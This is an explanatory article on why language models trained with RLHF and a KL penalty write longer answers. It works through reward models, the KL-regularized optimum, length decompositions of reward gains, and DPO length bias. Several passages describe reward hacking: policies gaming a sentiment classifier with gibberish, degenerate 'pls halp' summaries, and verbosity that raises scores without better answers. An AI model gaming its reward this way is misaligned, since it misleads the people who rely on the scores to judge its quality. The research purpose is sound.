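# Response length growth in RLHF despite a KL penalty

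## What does RLHF with a KL penalty optimize?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that score well on a learned reward, which stands in for human judgment. Models tend to give longer answers after this training, and in several studies most of the measured gain in reward came from the extra length. To limit how far the model moves from its starting version, developers usually add a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the model moves. The penalty does not specifically target length, and answers still grow while it is in force. Explaining this growth requires knowing what the reward and the penalty jointly optimize, which in theory can be worked out exactly.

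### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which is called the *policy* in reinforcement learning.

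OpenAI researchers developed RLHF with a KL penalty for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applies it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses it to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training in the most detail, for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows many kinds of instructions.

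InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts by hand, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Later stages start from the SFT model, which usually also serves as the *reference policy*, the model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to.

Labelers next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Rankings have a practical advantage over ratings. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted over time. Comparisons are noisy too, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

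A reward model then turns the pairs into a score for any answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x,y₁) and r(x,y₂), it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))].

The difference between two rewards is thus the log odds of the preference. If the rewards are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. It does this by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a pair, y_l is the loser, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

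Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training should arrive at. The formula also gives each answer only one number, which combines everything that influenced the labelers, whether accuracy, tone or length, so their effects can't be separated later in training. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences even on ordinary answers. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

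### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in these studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π || π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and E the average over answers that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", in the phrase of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning.

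For a single prompt the best policy follows from a few lines of calculus. Treat the probability of each answer as an unknown, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. The logarithm of π/π_ref then equals r/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

The sign ∝ leaves out a normalizing factor, 1/Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives the short proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well because the objective is strictly concave. The same formula holds when the reward comes from automatically checking whether an answer is correct, as in training on math problems.

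To illustrate the formula, suppose the reference policy gives only three answers to a prompt. Answer A is common and scores 0, B is less common and scores 1, and C is rare and scores 2.

| | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 0) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |
| Probability of B (reward 1) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | under 0.001 |
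| Probability of C (reward 2) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | over 0.999 |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| KL from the reference, in nats | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 2.99 |

At β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e, about 2.7. C's odds relative to A therefore rise by a factor of 7.4, but C is still the least likely of the three. At β = 0.1, the factor per point is about 22,000, and C becomes the most likely. In every column, the optimal policy reweights answers that the reference policy already gives. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward, though real language models assign almost every string a probability slightly above zero.

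Training only approximates this optimum, because PPO and the newer GRPO use surrogate objectives and finite samples. Ziegler and colleagues were able to estimate the true optimum in a small test with a known reward. Their policies fell well short of it after two million training samples, but longer training closed most of the gap. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, aims for the same optimum by a different method. It solves the formula for the reward, which gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry model. The policy can then learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

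### Measuring the distance

The objective compares whole answers, but in practice developers charge the penalty token by token. The two agree, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens and the logarithm turns a product into a sum:

KL(π || π_ref) = E[Σ_t log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))].

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it in the answer. The KL of a whole answer is thus the expected sum of its per-token log-probability ratios, over answers drawn from the policy. A single ratio can be negative, when the policy samples a token to which it gives a lower probability than the reference does, but the expected sum cannot. A token to which both models give the same probability adds nothing. The ratios are computed for every token, but in the setup of Stiennon and colleagues the reward model scores only the finished summary.

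KL divergence is measured in *nats* when it is computed with natural logarithms. A divergence of one nat means that the policy's answers are e (about 2.7) times as probable under the policy as under the reference, taking the geometric mean. For one of their tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a happy tone, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens. If the 10 nats were spread evenly, each token would have 0.42 nats and be about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and the full continuation would be about 22,000 times as probable.

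They reached such targets by adjusting β during training, since runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. β sets how much reward is deducted per unit of divergence, but it doesn't alone determine how much divergence a run ends up with.

### A prior, and evidence that may be wrong

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the closed form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Up to a constant that does not depend on the policy, the training objective equals −β·KL(π || π*), so maximizing it moves the policy toward the posterior.

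Korbak and colleagues begin their case for this reading with what happens without the penalty. Pure reward maximization puts all probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. This is a problem because a language model is valuable partly for the variety of what it can write. The penalty changes the target from one best answer to a distribution over many answers. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account is incomplete and does not explain, for example, why reward in some RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL.

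"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it. If answers grow because PPO approximates the target poorly, a better algorithm might help. If the target itself favors long answers, because the reward favors them and the prior penalizes them only slightly, a better algorithm will produce them more reliably.

### Soft optimization

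KL-regularized training is a form of *soft optimization*, a family of methods that raise a score while staying close to a trusted distribution, instead of maximizing the score outright. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another such method, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and samples at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might, for instance, weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 never gives A, gives B five times in six and gives C otherwise. It excludes actions below a score threshold, while the KL optimum shifts probability smoothly toward higher scores. Both methods rescale the probabilities of a base distribution, and the protection they offer is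 only as good as that distribution. Taylor proved a bound on the expected cost of quantilizing relative to the base, but MIRI warns that the method "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution".

RLHF puts the SFT model in this role. It is reasonable to trust the model to write coherent text on the topic of the prompt, but this doesn't establish that the answers it already gives are safe to reweight by a flawed score.

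### What the penalty was meant to prevent

The KL penalty was designed to keep a policy from earning high reward with bad text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, rewarding it with a classifier's score for positive sentiment. The policy learned to continue almost any passage with the same string of exclamation marks and stray words ("sound flowed instantly easily easily easily"), which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. When they added a bonus for varied output, the policy produced more varied gibberish. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder version of this failure when they trained policies with progressively weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model's predicted preference for them kept rising. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The most heavily optimized policy wrote long, misspelled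 summaries from a template in which someone was "stubbornly" doing something and the text ended with "pls halp".

Both teams used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores were meaningful. Ouyang and colleagues likewise added their per-token penalty to curb overoptimization of the reward model.

The KL penalty works against gibberish. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth answer, a nonsense string with a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 8 (these figures are also illustrative). At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the string a probability of about two in a billion. The string becomes more likely than C only when β drops below roughly 0.24, and at β = 0.1 it gets nearly all the probability. The penalty suppresses the string only because it is improbable under the reference policy,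 not because the formula tests quality in any other way, so the penalty is much less effective against a reward flaw that favors ordinary, fluent answers.

*Reward gaming* means raising the measured reward without a matching increase in what the reward was meant to measure. One example is nonsense text that a sentiment classifier scores highly, which a strong enough KL penalty suppresses. A *residual exploit* is reward gaming that persists despite the penalty.

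Length is the leading candidate for what RLHF with a KL penalty optimizes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical ones, and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

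## How much of the reward gain comes from longer answers?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their RLHF summarization models had learned to write longer summaries, and they warned that length could account for much of the improvement. They had tried to limit the effect by keeping only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens. When they also corrected statistically for length, people's preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Since 50% would mean no preference, length accounted for about a quarter of the model's lead on these figures.

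Growth was larger on open-ended instructions. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's answers averaged 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 samples raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but its models could write at most 300 tokens, so the unit is almost certainly characters.) *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports a smaller increase for summaries, from 132 characters to 161 after RLHF. Later work also cites *WebGPT* (2021), which describes training GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, for length growth, but the paper contains no figures on it.

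In all of this, length was a nuisance to correct for. Singhal and colleagues instead asked how much of the reward gain it explains.

### The three training runs

The three sets of preference pairs differ in where their labels come from. The WebGPT set, which Nakano and colleagues released, has about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question site Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, and that reply counts as worse.

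For each set, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps at β = 0.04. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network, so that each run fit on two GPUs. They then sampled 500 answers of up to 256 tokens from each model, using prompts outside the training data.

### Splitting the gain

The reward models scored longer answers higher even before PPO, so a policy could raise its average reward just by writing longer answers. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared SFT and PPO answers within each bucket.

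Suppose there are only two length buckets, short and long. The SFT model's short answers average a reward of 0 and its long ones average 1. It writes short answers 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.20. After PPO, both kinds of answer score 0.05 higher, and 80% of the answers are now long. The average rises to 0.85, a gain of 0.65. Only 0.05 of this, or 8%, comes from higher scores at a given length. The other 0.60 comes from writing long answers more often.

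The first part is the *non-length reward gain*. In general it is

NRG = Σ_b w_b·(r′_b − r_b),

where r_b and r′_b are the average rewards in bucket b before and after PPO, and w_b is the bucket's share of all answers from both models. Suppose that the models supply equally many answers and that every bucket holds some from each. The rest of the gain is then exactly

Σ_b (q_b − p_b)·(r_b + r′_b)/2,

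where p_b and q_b are the shares of SFT and PPO answers that fall in the bucket. This second sum is the reward from moving answers between buckets. In the toy case it comes to 0.60, as it should.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
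| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The shift to longer answers accounted for almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT, nearly three quarters on RLCD, and a little under half on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons why Stack differs. Its SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens under a limit of 256, which left little room to grow, and technical questions may give a reward model useful signals besides length. The way reward varies with length could also contribute. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that scores rise almost linearly with length among short answers, level off among longer ones, and in some cases dip slightly among the longest. If the Stack reward model follows this pattern, extra tokens added less reward because the answers were already long. After PPO, the Stack policy tended to keep writing without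 stopping, so with a higher limit, length might have accounted for more than 53.4% of the gain.

The percentages are less exact than they look. Average rewards before and after PPO, reported elsewhere in the paper, imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10, which don't match the totals in the table above. With these gains as the denominators, the non-length shares would be about 3%, 70% and 23%. The three datasets would stay in the same order, but the figure for Stack would change considerably.

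Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward it optimizes. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, it tended to score longer answers lower, and PPO training against it had not increased answer length by convergence. They note that a short refusal is often harmless.

### A reward for length alone

If most of the reward gain is length, a reward that measures nothing else might produce a similar model. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula

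R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

which equals 1 when an answer hits the target length L and falls off in a straight line on either side. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 100-token answer on WebGPT thus earns 0.64 whether it is right, wrong or off topic. In the main version of this experiment the KL penalty stayed in place. For comparison they also tried a method with no training at all, which draws eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest.

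AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators then compared the answers with ordinary SFT answers. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Win rate against the SFT model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length-only reward, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
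| Longest of 8 SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On all three datasets, policies trained with a reward based only on token count beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained with the learned reward. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points, so differences of one or two points mean little. This is a poor result for the reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

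This does not mean that the judge simply rewards length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 18 tokens more than the SFT model, about half the increase of the policy trained on the learned reward, yet it scored within two points of that policy. The longest-of-8 answers were longer than the length-only policy's but won slightly less than half of their comparisons. The pattern was the same on RLCD. Choosing the longest sample worked only on Stack.

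Singhal and colleagues explain this by the KL penalty. Repetitive padding is improbable under the SFT model, so a policy that must reach a target length while staying close to that model may add description instead. When the penalty was removed, answers on WebGPT and RLCD got longer while win rates fell to 53% and 51%, which fits this explanation. Another, simpler reason may be that the length-only reward falls above the target length, which discourages rambling, whereas picking the longest of eight samples favors it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, the reward measured only length, but the policy's answers changed in other ways too.

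How much the tie means also depends on the judge. AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 simulated annotators, each a different prompt given to GPT-4, ChatGPT or an older OpenAI model. The pool agrees with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person does (66%). But it also picks the longer of two answers 64% of the time, so length may account for much of a 58% or 63% win rate. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may have a length bias. They also compared each policy only with the SFT model, and two policies that do equally well against it can still differ when a judge compares them directly.

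Human judges would not automatically have settled the matter, since people in the AlpacaFarm study chose the longer answer 62% of the time. Instructions to judges can make a difference. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had labelers choose the summary that made better use of its own length, and length then had no significant effect on judged quality.

### Length, or what the length contains?

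The bucket method is observational, so it attributes to length every difference between long and short answers, including any useful content. In two WebGPT examples from Singhal and colleagues, PPO lengthened the answers in similar ways but improved only the first. Asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and discussed the other options in a long paragraph. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one reasonable sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model started the same way, then added safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort.

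Nakano and colleagues asked their labelers to give some credit for added content. Labelers were to look first for unsupported information, then at whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then for additional helpful information. They were to consider irrelevant material last, except in extreme cases. A labeler who followed these instructions would often have good reason to choose the longer answer.

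*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) later found a similar pattern in human judgments. It compared concise and detailed answers by GPT-4 with a fixed set of reference answers. Human judges preferred the concise answers to the references 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62% of the time. When the references were similar in length to the answers being tested, the figures were 30% and 56%. Matching the lengths thus cut the gap between concise and detailed answers by about half, from 51 percentage points to 26.

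On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths of SFT and PPO answers hardly overlap, so comparing answers within a length bucket relies on unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO answers. This makes the 2.0% non-length share for WebGPT fragile. Singhal and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the analysis on a run with a stronger KL penalty and shorter answers. The non-length share in that run was 15.1%, which is still small.

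The other problem is that each bucket mixes prompts. Both models answered the same questions, so the total gain is a fair comparison. Within a bucket, however, the SFT and PPO answers may belong to different questions, and reward scores have no common baseline across questions. If the SFT model writes at length only when a question calls for it, while the PPO model writes at length about everything, the within-bucket average could hide real improvement. With a different mix of questions, it could overstate the improvement. Comparing answers of similar length to the same prompt would avoid the problem but discard most of the data.

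A causal test would change only an answer's length and measure the effect on reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, came close to this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers. The rewriter also makes fixes nobody requested, so a single rewrite is not enough. In one of their examples, a movie review full of typos scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o only to change whether the review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Their method therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that side effects common to both cancel out.

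Reber and colleagues applied their rewriting method to several reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested, and they concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This weakens the claim that reward models favor length itself. The result is less informative about the WebGPT run, which used an older and different reward model. A policy in training can also lengthen its answers in whatever way raises reward most, which may not be how GPT-4o lengthens them. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to a model trained on it. Their method also assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. That is harder to accept for length than for an opening vowel, since shortening an answer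 removes material and lengthening it adds some.

The bucket figures are best read as the share of the gain that came from longer answers and their content together. The share from extra words alone is probably smaller, and no one has measured it for these runs. The distinction affects whether the growth counts as reward gaming. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list verbosity among "feature-level" exploits, which they call the most common kind. They define these as surface traits that correlate with high scores without causing success at the task. The long answer about beds fits that definition much better than the one about magnets.

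### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Singhal and colleagues used one model family at one size, and their reward model for WebGPT chose the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. A reward model that weak may have had little besides length to learn from. As a check, they trained 13-billion-parameter reward models, which were only slightly more accurate. Answers still grow longer with the much larger policies and better reward models that have appeared since.

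*Writing-Zero* (2025) compared 32-billion-parameter models on creative writing. The average response length was 1,872 for a model trained with GRPO against an ordinary reward model, and 1,251 for a supervised fine-tuned model. Nearly half of the difference (292 of 621) was explanation or praise that the first model appended to its own text. Few studies have counted such padding directly. With a reward model that writes a critique before judging, the average length was 1,292, with less self-explanation than in the supervised model.

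Developers of widely used models also see this growth. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) notes that answer length "can rapidly increase" during RLHF when the reward doesn't correct for it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO pushed answers close to the maximum length the model could generate. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, but a length-controlled run gained at least as much with almost no increase in length.

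The last result suggests that a policy can often achieve its improvement without the extra length. *How2Everything* (2026) found a less favorable trade-off when training models to write step-by-step instructions. It used an automatic score as the reward, and some runs added a second reward for staying near the length of a reference answer.

| Model | Score and length with the length reward | Score and length without it |
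|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.5 (98 tokens) | 54.4 (130 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 (97 tokens) | 67.0 (149 tokens) |

For the larger model, about 52 more tokens came with 18 more points. *How2Everything* treats the difference as verbosity hacking. The numbers would look the same if some of the added steps were worth including, and the score is a poor test of whether they were because it was also the training reward.

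*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined what the extra text adds when a language model grades answers against checklists, called rubrics. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers satisfied the items that require something to be absent. Longer answers also made more factual claims, each with some chance of being wrong, and factual accuracy during training was consistent with that. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the policy adds real content and errors together, which a split into "length" and "quality" does not capture well.

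One result counts against assuming that longer answers are worse. *GIFT* (2025) tested a new training method that produced much longer answers than GRPO, averaging 4,291 tokens against 2,203 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,327 against 2,369 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The new method also had higher length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, at 49% against 35% for the smaller model and 61% against 53% for the larger. These rates estimate how the comparisons would have gone at equal length. Because the figures compare trained models with each other and not with their starting points, they don't show how much either method gained from longer answers.

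None of these studies reports a non-length reward gain, and the 2023 decomposition is still the standard reference. In June 2026, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* called it the cleanest precedent for an apparent quality gain that is mostly length, but noted that the evidence all comes from chat models trained with RLHF. Outside that setting, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 models against language-model graders without an effective KL penalty. On a benchmark of professional questions, answers grew toward the 5,000-token limit with every grader, and by the end of training the limit cut off 35% to 96% of them. The paper says these observations cannot distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation of the reward.

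*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that three recent reward models with 8 billion parameters still tend to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score.

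## Why do reward models and training objectives favor length?

Preference data favor longer answers only slightly. In the pairs that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, where 50% would mean no preference for length. The reward models they trained on those pairs follow length much more closely. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation was highest on WebGPT even though its data favored longer answers the least.

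### From a weak preference to a strong correlation

Part of the gap arises because a correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length, not how much. If all a reward model learned from WebGPT was that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the longer answer an average reward advantage of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. That advantage is small, but the correlation could still be close to 1, because only length would change the score. A reward model that also recognized accurate answers could give length the same advantage and have a lower correlation, since accuracy would change its scores too.

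The WebGPT reward model comes close to having learned only length. It agrees with the labelers 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The Stack reward model beats that rule by about 10 points, and the RLCD model by about 17. The RLCD model had clearly learned other things, yet its scores correlated with length nearly as strongly as the WebGPT model's, so a lack of other signals can't fully explain the preference for length.

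Optimization then magnifies even a small advantage. Again as an illustration, an advantage of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300 under the optimal policy at β = 0.04, the value in these runs. PPO stops well short of that optimum, but a preference that is barely detectable in the labels can still have a large effect on the policy if nothing else in the reward offsets it.

### What reward models learn with confidence

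Singhal and colleagues looked for the origin of the correlation between length and reward in the training of the reward models. After each pass through the data except the first, they subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's for every training pair. The average of a pair's differences across these passes is the model's confidence in that pair. It is negative if, on average, the model gives the rejected answer the higher reward.

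Most pairs ended up with a confidence near zero, which means that the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. When Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by confidence, the share in which the preferred answer was longer rose steadily with confidence. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs the model got confidently right, and most of its confident mistakes came from scoring a longer answer above the shorter one that was preferred. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where length also accounted for the largest share of the reward gain.

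They interpret the pattern to mean that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, dominates training. The pattern alone doesn't establish this, because any reward model whose scores rise with length will be confidently right when the longer answer wins and confidently wrong when it loses, whatever caused the scores to rise.

Singhal and colleagues also tested more directly whether easy pairs cause the bias, by training new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of the data. If easy pairs were the source, the correlation should have largely disappeared. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Easy pairs may therefore explain much of the bias on Stack but little of it elsewhere. A surplus of pairs in which the longer response wins is not the whole cause either, since the correlation on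 RLCD was still 0.62 after they balanced the data by length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem. Many different reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't show which one is right. If thorough answers are usually longer, a reward for thoroughness and a reward for length will rank most training pairs the same way. They differ on long answers that aren't thorough, and a policy can produce many more of those during training than the data contain.

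### Length bias outside the training data

DPO can make a policy's answers much longer than those in its training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. Preferred answers in HH average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. For the summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected answers in the data.

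In one HH run, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training increased length and KL divergence but not the win rate.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it defines an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref). Park and colleagues found that this reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the training data, but that length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the trained policy wrote. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68, similar to what Singhal and colleagues found for ordinary reward models, although Park and colleagues did not separate the answers by prompt. They conclude that DPO, much like RLHF with a reward model, lengthens answers because the reward is biased on answers unlike those it was trained on.

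The contrast between the two sets of answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the implicit reward would rise with length on the policy's own answers even if training had taught the policy nothing about length. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the sum of its per-token log ratios. On the policy's own answers, those ratios are positive on average, so the sum tends to grow with the number of tokens. For example, if each token added 0.1 nats on average, a 100-token answer would total 10 nats and a 200-token answer 20. This argument doesn't apply to answers in the training data, because they come from other writers. Answer length did double, but the variance figures can't show how much of the increase the implicit reward caused.

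Lamparth and colleagues point out that any reward can depend on length more strongly for some sets of answers than for others. A reward model can therefore look unbiased on a benchmark and still favor longer answers among those a policy writes during training.

### The sum over tokens in DPO

The same sum appears in DPO's training loss. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that it makes DPO favor length even apart from any bias in the data. For a preferred answer of T_w tokens and a rejected one of T_l tokens, DPO tries to increase the margin

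Δ = β·Σ_{t=1}^{T_w} log(π/π_ref) − β·Σ_{t=1}^{T_l} log(π/π_ref),

where each ratio is for the token at position t of the answer in question. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that every token in both answers has a log ratio of 0.05. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the margin is 0.5. If the lengths are the other way round, it is −0.5. Nothing distinguishes the two cases except length (the numbers are illustrative). Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates the reward of long winners and underestimates that of short ones, and so learns more from long, plausible answers than from short, sound ones.

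The last step does not follow from the margin alone, because DPO weights each pair by σ(−Δ), which shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, the pair with the long winner gets a weight of 0.38 and the pair with the short winner 0.62, so the inflated margin reduces the long winner's influence. An opposing effect is that the gradient sums over tokens, so a 200-token winner raises the probability of 200 tokens, while a 100-token loser lowers that of only 100. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

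Lu and colleagues tested their explanation by changing how DPO counts tokens. Their variant, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains, and computes the margin from those. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The preferred answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They started from Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Training with DPO raised the average to 51.0 on the subset with longer preferred answers, but cut it to 40.6 on the subset with shorter ones. Training with SamPO on the latter subset gave 49.7. Since the DPO and SamPO runs on that subset used the same data, the way DPO counts tokens must have caused the drop.

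This shows that the sum can do damage, but benchmark scores say little about answer length. The lengths themselves are less consistent.

| Average answer length in tokens | Before | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on HH | – | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained on Reddit summaries | – | 54 | 70 |

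DPO added 110 tokens to Tulu 2's responses and SamPO still added 77, so unequal token counts explain at most about a third of the growth. SamPO's responses were less than half as long as DPO's on HH, but longer than DPO's on the Reddit summaries. Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses did not grow under DPO, which Lu and colleagues attribute to Meta's extensive earlier preference training. The data and the starting model evidently matter at least as much as DPO's sum over tokens.

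The sum is also not a mistake, since the derivation of DPO requires it. SamPO changes the objective on purpose.

### Division by length in GRPO

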